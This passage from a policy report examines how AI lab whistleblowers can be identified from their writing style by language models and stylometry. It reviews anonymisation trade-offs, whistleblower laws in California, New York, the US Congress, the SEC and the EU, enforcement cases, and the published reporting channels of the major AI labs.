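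Ma and colleagues tested the defence against several attribution programs, including some that were not used to design it. They left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. They also warn that making a person's posts resemble other people's could lead to those people being wrongly identified. If a whistleblower works on a team of five, the other four may well have the most similar writing styles, which would put them at risk of being wrongly identified.

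### Removing details

All these methods try to keep the content of a text, which is often enough to identify a whistleblower. Take an invented sentence from a report about an AI lab:

*Original:* "I was frankly gobsmacked when, twenty minutes into the launch call on 3 March, the VP binned our third persuasion eval – it'd failed 14 of 60 prompts, same as I'd warned in January."

*Restyled:* "On 3 March, twenty minutes into the launch call, a vice president cancelled our team's third persuasion evaluation. The model had failed on 14 of 60 prompts, as I had warned in January."

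*Generalised:* "In early 2026, a senior manager cancelled a safety test before a model's launch, although the model had performed badly in it."

| Cue | Original | Restyled | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slang, contractions and the dash | Yes | No | No |
| The date and the moment in the call | Yes | Yes | No |
| The number of failed prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| The writer's team | Yes | Yes | No |
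| The writer's warning in January | Yes | Yes | No |
| A manager cancelled a safety test after poor results | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The restyled version might keep a program that counts words from identifying the author, but the vice president only has to remember who gave the warning in January. Suppose 12 people on the call knew the test score and only one of them had given that warning. Restyling still leaves only one candidate. Cutting the last clause leaves 12, but it also removes the evidence that managers knew about the problem in advance.

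The generalised version reveals much less about the writer, but it is also much less useful to a regulator, who would not know which records to ask for or whom to interview. The company could truthfully reply that it cancels tests for many reasons. Generalising may not even protect the writer. If the lab cancelled only one safety test that spring, the manager who cancelled it will recognise the event and can still narrow the suspects to the people who knew about it.

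*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (2024), by Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, presents a tool that rates how much each word or phrase in a report could help identify the whistleblower. The whistleblower can correct the ratings and decide what the report needs to keep. The tool then removes or generalises the risky parts, and a language model turns the broken sentences that remain into coherent, neutral prose. The whistleblower's review matters because no program could know, for example, that only one person gave a warning in January.

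The researchers tried the tool on court cases and on excerpts from a real whistleblower's testimony, then measured its effect on authorship attribution using film reviews by 62 people. The attribution program's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 31.2%, which is still about 19 times the accuracy of random guessing. The rewritten reviews kept up to 73% of their meaning, as measured by a similarity score. It is hard to judge from film reviews' similarity scores whether a rewritten whistleblower report would still be useful, because losing one date can make a report impossible to investigate.

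No tool can remove this trade-off, because the facts that let an investigator check a claim are often known to only a few people. But some details identify the writer without helping the investigator. For example, the writer can leave out that the cancellation came twenty minutes into the call and how she felt about it.

### Where the model runs

A whistleblower who asks a language model to rewrite her report has to give it the original, which still contains her style and every detail she plans to remove. If she uses a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, the company may keep a copy of the original with her account name and the time. If she works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that company may be the employer she is reporting. Its investigators could then search the chatbot's logs for the name of the cancelled test and identify her without stylometry.

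If a whistleblower rewrites a report with their lab's own model, the lab might recognise the model's style and would then have good reason to check its logs. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of those written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A report that a person wrote and a model then restyled may be harder to recognise.

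Rewriting the report with a rival lab's chatbot keeps it out of the employer's logs but gives confidential information to a competitor. The employer could treat that as misconduct, no matter how justified the report was.

An open model that runs on the whistleblower's own computer avoids both problems, since the text never has to leave the machine. Dilworth used local models partly to keep text away from outside companies. The model doesn't have to be large, since Khan and colleagues got their main results with one of only 3 billion parameters. A work laptop would be a bad place to run it, because the employer may be able to see what is on the laptop.

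A local model is less useful for checking whether the disguise has worked. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, was far worse at naming authors than the best closed models. A stronger model may still identify who wrote a disguised report even if a local model can't.

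## What does whistleblower law protect, and does it forbid unmasking?

If an employer identifies a whistleblower, her remaining protection is the law. Whistleblower laws mainly punish employers who retaliate, and do much less to stop them from working out who made a report. None of the main laws covering AI lab staff in California, New York or the European Union expressly forbids a company from comparing an anonymous report with its employees' writing. But regulators and courts have used more general rules to penalise a few attempts to identify or expose whistleblowers.

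### Who California protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates the safety of the most powerful AI models and protects whistleblowers. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties.

The law gives special protection only to a "covered employee". Section 1107 of the state's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm, and a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone.

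A covered employee can report a "catastrophic risk", which must be foreseeable and material. A model would have to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
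- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Section 1107.1 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from such a risk, or a breach of SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. The section does not mention journalists or the public.

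Other employees rely on section 1102.5, an older law that covers every industry but only protects reports of illegal conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that SB 53 expanded what all employees can report under this law by making more conduct illegal. For example, a large developer now breaks the law if it publishes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A recruiter who learned of such a statement would be protected if she reported it to a government agency. She would probably not be protected for reporting a grave danger that involved no illegal conduct.

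### The anonymous channel and the small pool

Section 1107.1 also requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

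These rules help ensure that someone acts on a report, but they also expose its contents to more people. The section does not require the company to paraphrase a report before its directors read it. To provide monthly updates, the company also needs a way to reach an unnamed whistleblower, who provides another sample of her writing each time she answers a follow-up question.

The narrow definition of a covered employee can also make anonymous reporters easier to identify. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, and only the 60 who are covered can use the channel. An anonymous report must then have come from one of those 60. If a style comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 20 for one of them, the formula from the discussion of employers gives a 25% probability that she wrote it, compared with 0.7% for a pool of 3,000. If the report also mentions something that only six of the 60 knew, including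 her, the probability rises to 80%.

The company may even have a signed list of the pool. It must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each one a written notice every year. If it sends written notices, it must make sure that every covered employee acknowledges receiving one.

LawAI concludes that companies can probably identify internal whistleblowers, especially if other staff can't use the internal reporting channel, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying. A company could reduce this risk by opening the channel to all employees. LawAI thinks all employees would probably be legally protected if they used it to report violations of law, but is less sure that companies must give them access.

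A whistleblower could argue that the law implicitly bans unmasking, because a process doesn't let someone "anonymously disclose" information if the company then runs the text through a program that identifies authors. This is a reasonable reading of the section's purpose, but a company could answer that its duty ends when it accepts reports without names.

### Critics of SB 53

Early drafts of the law's whistleblower rules covered contractors, board members and every employee, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in early September 2025, shortly before the law passed, removed most of these people from coverage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared exposure of their trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly.

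The law lets a covered employee report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so its text does not support the newspaper's report that staff generally have protection only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the law uses those incidents to define which employees are covered, not which dangers they can report.

Criticism of the high threshold is better founded. An engineer can rarely show whether a flaw in a new model might seriously injure 40 people or 60. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that such qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive, and may deter staff with reasonable concerns. LawAI adds that the definition excludes cyberattacks, however large, that a person directs a model to carry out, and harms that add up over many separate incidents.

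An employee may report anonymously through the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who sincerely but unreasonably fears a catastrophe can therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under that section if the company punishes her.

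The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules. A company with $500 million in revenue a year takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, and the law makes it easier to win. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for a quick court order, and the judge must consider whether refusing it would discourage her colleagues from reporting.

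Reports to the state have some confidentiality, but less than the critics want. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about covered employees' reports, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* prohibits compromising an employee's confidentiality in it. Combining the reports will do little to hide who made them if only two or three arrive in a year. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep the identity of callers to the state's whistleblower hotline confidential during the initial review, but does not explicitly guarantee the same afterwards.

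### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers more people and more dangers. It protects current and former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger threatens fewer than 50 people. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York chose to rely on this law to protect AI company staff when it passed its own AI safety act, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

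But section 740 can make it harder to stay anonymous. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer and give it a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. Exceptions include cases where there is imminent and serious danger to the public or where the employee reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence. If she raises a concern with her manager and later reports it to an agency, the manager will have reason to suspect her. She could perhaps notify the employer anonymously, but she might then have trouble proving that she did.

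Section 740 neither requires an anonymous channel nor prohibits the employer from looking for the person who reported.

### Bills in Congress

No U.S. federal law yet specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would cover reports made to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a suitable person at the company.

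An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill creates no anonymous channel, no duty to keep a reporter's identity secret and no ban on trying to discover it. If she filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor, the department would have to notify her employer. She would usually have little anonymity left by then, but an employee who suspects that her employer has identified her would have to confirm that she was the reporter to get a remedy.

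The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour issues, and 22 organisations urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, while the Senate's version had passed only in committee. An amendment proposed for the Senate floor would therefore still have needed a Senate vote and then the House's agreement.

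The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release in June. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection for employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law", which would not cover reports of dangerous but legal acts. The summary mentions no anonymous channel.

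The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, while leaving general laws in force. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 apply to all industries, so they would probably stay in force. California's section 1107.1 might be suspended because it applies only to frontier developers. If it were, California staff could lose both the anonymous channel and the protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law. This fits poorly with the claim in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, that the draft would raise leading state whistleblower protections to a national standard, though the final wording could resolve the conflict.

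On 23 July, Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another AI safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An employee who is now deciding whether to report cannot rely on any of these proposals.

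### Reporting to the securities regulator through a lawyer

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower can report a possible breach of securities law to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without giving her name and still qualify for a reward, if a lawyer represents her. The lawyer checks her identity, keeps a signed copy of the submission form and sends the information to the SEC. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the reward is 10% to 30% of the money collected. She must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her.

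As the intermediary, the lawyer can write the report in their own words, but the SEC's rules do not require this. If the lawyer attaches a ten-page memo that the client wrote, the report will still contain the client's writing style even though her name is withheld.

The SEC must also keep more than a whistleblower's name confidential. With limited exceptions, its staff may not disclose information "which could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower", including information the whistleblower supplied. This seems to cover a passage if a language model can name its author. But the SEC may have to give the information to a defendant once it brings a public case, and the duty of confidentiality does not bind the employer.

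The main obstacle for lab staff is that an unsafe model is not a securities violation, though a company may commit one by telling investors it tested the model thoroughly when it did not. Private companies can violate securities law too, since they also sell shares to investors. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

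Dodd-Frank does not protect staff from retaliation if they report only through an internal channel. The US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that a whistleblower must have reported to the SEC to get that protection. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports of fraud, but mostly at companies with publicly traded securities. The Act also requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting and auditing.

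### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has wider coverage than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants who learn of a breach through their work, as well as relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation. Organisations with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower can also go straight to an outside authority. Each member state decides whether organisations have to accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as any other whistleblower.

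The Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act from August 2026. The Act's obligations are broad enough to cover many warnings about dangerous models, though not all. For example, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate that risk, so a report that a lab ignored a serious danger could well describe a breach.

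The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it without giving their names and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that American staff might take concerns there if no American agency has comparable expertise. They cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the US government would understand and act on their concerns.

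An American could send the AI Office useful evidence, but the Directive would probably not help her if a lab in San Francisco fired her. The Directive works through member states' national laws, and her contract would be subject to California law. She would need American protection, and a report to a European agency may not qualify for it. Section 1107.1, for instance, lists the Attorney General and federal authorities but no foreign authorities.

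### Testing each law for a ban

Laws that protect a whistleblower's identity mostly restrict the people who receive the report. The table compares what these laws require with what an employer may do to find the author.

| Law or proposal | Who must protect the reporter's identity | Express ban on trying to identify the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously | No |
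| New York, section 740 | Nobody | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Nobody | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | The SEC and its staff | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Those who receive and handle reports | No |

Article 16 of the EU Directive comes closest to addressing writing style. People who handle a report may not disclose the reporter's identity to anyone outside the authorised staff unless she explicitly agrees. The same applies to any other information "from which the identity of the reporting person may be directly or indirectly deduced".

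The Directive's language is broad enough to include the wording of a report, because a model can now deduce the author from it. Lawyers would have thought of details such as a job title or meeting date when the EU adopted the Directive. Suppose a compliance officer forwards an anonymous complaint word for word to the executive it accuses, and the executive uses a chatbot to identify the writer. On a natural reading, the officer has disclosed information from which the executive could deduce the writer's identity.

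EU data protection law supports this reading by analogy. Under that law, whether information can identify someone depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the available technology. A method that costs 3 cents and takes a few seconds should meet that test if it works on the writer concerned. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered written comments that an EU agency had passed to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. The court held that a person's opinions are inherently linked to that person, but that whether a recipient can identify the person depends on the recipient's means. By the same reasoning, an unsigned report might identify its writer to an employer with ten years of her email, but not to an outsider.

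A company could object that this reading would make investigations impossible, since almost any detail in a report might help to identify someone. Investigators do have to reveal some details, because they cannot ask about a cancelled test without mentioning it. But they can usually avoid showing anyone the original sentences, so the objection is much weaker for wording.

Even the broad reading leaves a large gap, because Article 16 prohibits disclosure but not working out who the whistleblower is. An authorised compliance officer who compares the report with staff emails on the company's own computers has not necessarily disclosed anything. Giving the name to a manager would be disclosure, and pasting the report into another company's chatbot might be too. Article 16 also does not clearly stop an executive who finds the text in a newspaper from trying to identify its author.

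Privacy law may restrict how an employer searches for a whistleblower. An employer in the EU needs a legal basis for analysing its employees' emails, and the analysis must be necessary and proportionate. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. An employer would find it hard to justify scanning every employee's messages to find a lawful whistleblower, but would have a much better case if it were looking for someone who stole model weights.

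### When regulators punished the search

In June 2016, the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter whose author claimed to be a shareholder. It raised concerns about a senior recruit and about chief executive Jes Staley's role in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him that this was inappropriate, and the search stopped. The following month, he mistakenly believed he now had clearance and told the team to try again. The team got help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author.

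In May 2018, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley a total of £642,430 for breaching a general duty to act with "due skill, care and diligence". Because the letter criticised him, he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the investigation. He should also have got the agreement of the bank's whistleblowing experts before trying to identify the author. The Financial Conduct Authority's final notice did not rely on a rule against identifying whistleblowers.

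Staley kept his job, although Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. New York's financial regulator later fined the bank $15 million over the episode. The case shows that regulators can punish a search for a whistleblower even when it fails and nobody suffers retaliation. But they could act only because they enforce personal duties of conduct on senior bankers, and executives at AI labs have no equivalent duties. Google DeepMind is based in London, where general employment law protects staff who report dangers to health or safety but does not forbid an employer from trying to identify them.

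An American case came closer to treating the search as an offence. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that impedes people from communicating with the agency about possible violations. In January 2017, the SEC announced a settlement with HomeStreet, a Seattle bank. After the SEC asked about its accounting, HomeStreet assumed there was a whistleblower and tried to identify them. It suggested to one suspected whistleblower that it might refuse to pay their legal costs. HomeStreet paid $500,000 to settle this and the accounting charges, without admitting wrongdoing.

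HomeStreet had pressed people for answers and made what amounted to a financial threat. A secret comparison of writing styles would be a harder case for the SEC, since employees might never know about it and so would not feel impeded. If they knew their company routinely ran these comparisons, they might well stop reporting. The rule could arguably cover that, but only for reports about securities violations.

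Courts have also treated exposing a whistleblower as retaliation. Anthony Menendez, who worked in the finance department of the oil services company Halliburton, complained confidentially to the SEC about its accounting and raised the same concerns internally. When the SEC told the company to keep certain documents, its top lawyer inferred that Menendez had gone to the SEC. Halliburton then named him in an email to his colleagues, who began to avoid him. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that revealing his identity was itself retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and upheld a $30,000 award.

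Halliburton identified the whistleblower without stylometry, because the SEC's inquiry matched a complaint the company had already seen. The court penalised the company for telling his colleagues who he was, not for inferring his identity. Under the same reasoning, a lab could break the law by sharing a model's guess at a whistleblower's identity with her team, even if it never dismissed her.

US labour law has a stronger tradition than whistleblower law of protecting people from attempts to identify them. Employers may not coercively question workers about their union activity or give the impression of spying on it. The protection also covers workers who act together over their pay or conditions, but it excludes supervisors. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon may not be covered either, because it is not obviously about working conditions.

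### Proving that the employer knew

An employer cannot retaliate for a report without knowing who made it. Someone who sues for retaliation therefore usually has to show that the people who punished her knew about her report. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim partly because there was no evidence that the supervisor knew of the employee's legal complaint when the supervisor first proposed to transfer her.

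This requirement is hard for an anonymous whistleblower to meet, because the better she hides, the easier it is for her employer to argue that it didn't know she was the author. If the company identifies her from her writing and then fires her for "poor performance", she has to prove that it identified her, and she may not even know that anyone analyzed her writing.

However, the employer does not have to be certain that the employee made the report. Under the Department of Labor's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, it is enough that the employer "knew or suspected" it. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the procedure and burdens of proof from an aviation safety law, for which the department applies a similar rule. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), a federal appeals court held that a company could be liable for firing an employee it merely suspected of complaining to the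 workplace safety agency. The court reasoned that employers often act on suspicion, and that the law would protect few people if it covered only those whom the employer had identified with certainty.

A stylometric guess should therefore count if it led the employer to act. The legal issue is why the company dismissed her, and the program's accuracy has little bearing on that. A manager who fires someone because a chatbot gave a 34% probability that she wrote a report has acted on a suspicion, just as if a colleague had told him that it "sounds like" her. The guess should also count if an investigator relied on it to name her and a manager who had never heard of the report signed the dismissal on the investigator's recommendation. Courts often treat the bias of the person who recommended a decision as part of its cause.

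A computer search for the author could also leave better evidence than a hunch. If an investigator pasted the report and five employees' emails into a language model, the company may still have the prompt, the answer and a timestamp. The employee's lawyers could ask for those records in a lawsuit. The company might resist if its lawyers had ordered the search, because communications made to obtain legal advice are generally confidential.

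Even with those records, the employer can win by proving it would have dismissed her anyway. The investigation may supply the reason. If the access log shows that she opened a file she did not need for her job, the employer can say it dismissed her for mishandling confidential information.

The law is less consistent in protecting people whom an employer wrongly suspects. California's Section 1102.5 covers them because it prohibits retaliation when an employer "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". Section 1107.1 refers only to retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. If a program wrongly identifies a safety researcher as the author of a report about an illegal cover-up and her employer retaliates, she has a clear claim, but her claim would be uncertain if the report was about a catastrophic risk that broke no law.

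The federal bill has the same weakness as section 1107.1, since it prohibits retaliation for a lawful act "done by" the individual. A court might still protect someone who was punished for an act they didn't do. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police officer collected a campaign sign for his mother, and his superiors demoted him because they wrongly thought he was supporting the candidate. The US Supreme Court ruled that he could sue, since the employer's motive was what mattered. That decision rested on the constitutional rights of government employees, so staff at a private lab could cite it only as an analogy.

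The EU Directive shifts the burden of proof further in the whistleblower's favour. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify its actions. To benefit from this presumption, an anonymous whistleblower must be able to prove later that the report was hers. A case number or the password to a secure inbox could provide that proof without putting her name on the report. A colleague wrongly suspected of making the report cannot show that he made it, but he might argue that the Directive protects him as a colleague connected with the whistleblower.

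### Court orders to reveal an anonymous speaker

A company that cannot identify the author of an online post can sue an unnamed "Doe", typically for defamation or breach of contract, and then demand the account's records from the website or internet provider. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so US courts usually require the company to show that it has a real case before it can get the records.

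The most influential test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. A software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The court set out five steps:

1. The company must try to notify the anonymous speaker and allow time for a response.
2. It must identify the exact statements that it objects to.
3. It must state a valid legal claim.
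4. It must produce enough evidence to support each element of that claim.
5. The court then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court kept the requirements of notice and evidence but dropped the separate balancing step. Under that test, a company must have enough evidence to survive a request to dismiss the case before trial, except on points it cannot prove without knowing who the speaker is. A California appeals court adopted a similar test in *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), requiring notice and some evidence for each element of the claim. Other courts require less, especially when the speech is commercial or the claim is about copyright.

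In 2017, two California appeals courts applied these tests in cases involving Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers anonymously. In one, the games company Machine Zone said a reviewer had broken a confidentiality agreement by revealing secret information about its technology. The court refused to unmask the reviewer because the company had not shown that the review disclosed anything confidential. In the other, the software company ZL Technologies said several reviews were defamatory. The court found that some of them made factual claims that could be false and damaging, and that the company had shown enough to be allowed to learn who wrote them.

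A lab employee who posts an opinion about her company's safety culture is therefore in a much stronger position than one who posts a specific internal fact. The fact is usually more useful to the public but more likely to breach a confidentiality agreement, which would give the company grounds for a court order.

Language models let a company avoid this process. The First Amendment restricts governments, including courts that order disclosure, but it does not stop a private company from analysing a public post. An employer that asks a model who wrote the post does not have to notify the writer, show that she did anything wrong or persuade a judge that it needs her name. It can use the model's guess to decide whose work laptop to search. If it finds a draft of the post there, it no longer needs a court order to identify the writer.

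## How well do the labs' internal reporting channels protect identity?

No law clearly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, so staff who report internally depend mainly on their employer's own rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit led by Karl Koch, has campaigned for the labs to publish these rules. When Transformer published *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the only major lab that had done so. Anthropic then published one of its policies, and OpenAI published a revised version of its own in January 2026. Drew writes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that this could pressure other AI companies to follow.

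### What the companies have published

The table draws on the companies' public documents and on their answers to a survey.

| Company | Accepts anonymous reports | Who runs the intake | Who reads a report | Ban on trying to identify the reporter | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in writing or by voice | Compliance team | Compliance, investigators, subject experts | No express ban | Whether experts see the original text |
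| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | NAVEX, an outside supplier | Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Policy on other misconduct |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Google's ethics and compliance staff | Unclear | None in Google's reporting rules | Internal policies |
| Meta | Yes | Compliance and legal staff | For AI risks, governance staff and two senior managers (planned) | Unclear | Full whistleblower policy |
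| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Full policy |

OpenAI has published the most detail. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff who use its hotline, the Integrity Line, that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata would include the network address a report came from, but not the report's wording. OpenAI also promises to respect a reporter's request for anonymity. An employee could fairly take that to mean nobody will run her report through a model to identify her, but the policy does not expressly forbid this.

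OpenAI makes a stronger written promise to staff in the European Union. It agrees not to share information from which a reporter's identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced" with anyone except authorised personnel, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires it. The wording comes from the EU Directive and has the same gap, because authorised staff can still try to work out who the reporter is. Employees in San Francisco have only the general promise to share reports with a limited number of people who need to know.

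Who handles a report at OpenAI depends on the kind of report. If an employee alleges misconduct, the case may go to the Security team, which reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, but its policy has no rule that keeps reports away from staff who investigate leaks. The company's Integrity Line also accepts accusations that someone has leaked to the media or used unapproved messaging channels, so staff who are protecting one employee's identity may also be trying to identify another employee.

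A concern about an unsafe model goes to the Compliance team, which reviews it with experts on the subject. The experts on a particular safety test are often the people who worked on it, and they might recognise a colleague's argument immediately. OpenAI said in the survey that it can consult internal experts under procedures that "shield case details where necessary", but it has not published those procedures.

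Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI notes in its review that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, which sells hotline software, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also responsible for making sure that Anthropic follows the RSP. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum and the anonymous RSP channel. Outsiders can't tell from these documents how well an employee could hide her identity when reporting a concern outside the RSP.

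Google DeepMind's staff can use the channels of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* directs people who want to remain anonymous to a helpline. On the helpline's page, Alphabet warns that it cannot contact anonymous reporters, so they must check back for any questions from investigators. Google also lets staff post a letter to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board about suspected misconduct by the chief executive or other top managers. The letter can be anonymous, though the committee encourages writers to give their names so that it can contact them.

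Meta's February 2026 code of conduct directs staff to a reporting system called SpeakUp and promises to handle concerns "as confidentially as possible" (Meta, 2026). An earlier code, *Keep Building Better*, gave a web form and a telephone number for anonymous reports. Only staff can read the full whistleblower policy. In its survey answers, Meta said it was developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic AI risks. Staff could make these reports anonymously, but every report would eventually go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Both probably know the relevant teams well, and may have made the decision that a report criticises.

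xAI has published the least. In its June 2026 safety framework, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of an incident, but doesn't explain how an employee would escalate anything or whether she could do so anonymously. In an earlier survey, Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company answered that it had a policy but kept it private. If xAI counts as a large developer under California's SB 53, it must offer covered employees an anonymous channel.

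A published ban on identifying whistleblowers would help, but staff might have trouble enforcing it. AIWI points out that a company's internal policy usually creates no legal rights unless it explicitly grants them, and that American technology companies can generally dismiss staff at will.

### The path of a report

Hotlines differ in their details, but a written report usually goes through five stages.

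1. **Form.** The employee opens a web form, often on an outside supplier's site, and describes what happened. She may also attach documents. The system stores her own words exactly as she typed them.
2. **Case number.** The system gives her a case number and a password, so she can return without giving her name. This step copies none of her writing.
3. **Two-way mailbox.** She logs in to read the investigator's questions and answer them. The system adds her answers to the file, again in her own words.
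4. **Investigation.** A compliance officer reads the file and assigns it to an investigator. Either of them may paste her sentences into an email to an expert, a set of notes or a list of interview questions. Each paste creates another copy, often outside the hotline's system.
5. **Management summary.** The investigator reports the findings to managers and sometimes to directors. A summary in the investigator's words hides the reporter's style, but a quotation or an attached copy of the report shows it to people who may know her.

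The supplier's system can hide a whistleblower's name and network address at every stage without hiding her writing style. It also can't hide when she replies. If she answers questions only on days when one member of the team is on leave, an investigator may notice the pattern.

A telephone report could reveal less of a whistleblower's writing style. If the operator takes notes in their own words, the company receives the substance without her phrasing. A recording would give the company her voice, so a caller needs to know whether the hotline keeps notes or recordings.

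### What follow-up questions reveal

An investigator has good reasons to ask questions, but each answer adds to both the writing sample and the facts that narrow the candidate pool. Suppose an employee reports anonymously that her lab cancelled a safety test after bad results. At first, 40 people could have written the report. The investigator compares it with staff emails and gets a likelihood ratio of 5 for her, which never changes. With the formula used earlier, her answers would have this effect:

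| After she has sent | Total words | People who fit | Probability that she is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first report | 300 | 40 | 11% |
| An answer to "Which test was it, and when?" | 450 | 15 | 26% |
| An answer to "How did you learn the result?" | 600 | 4 | 63% |

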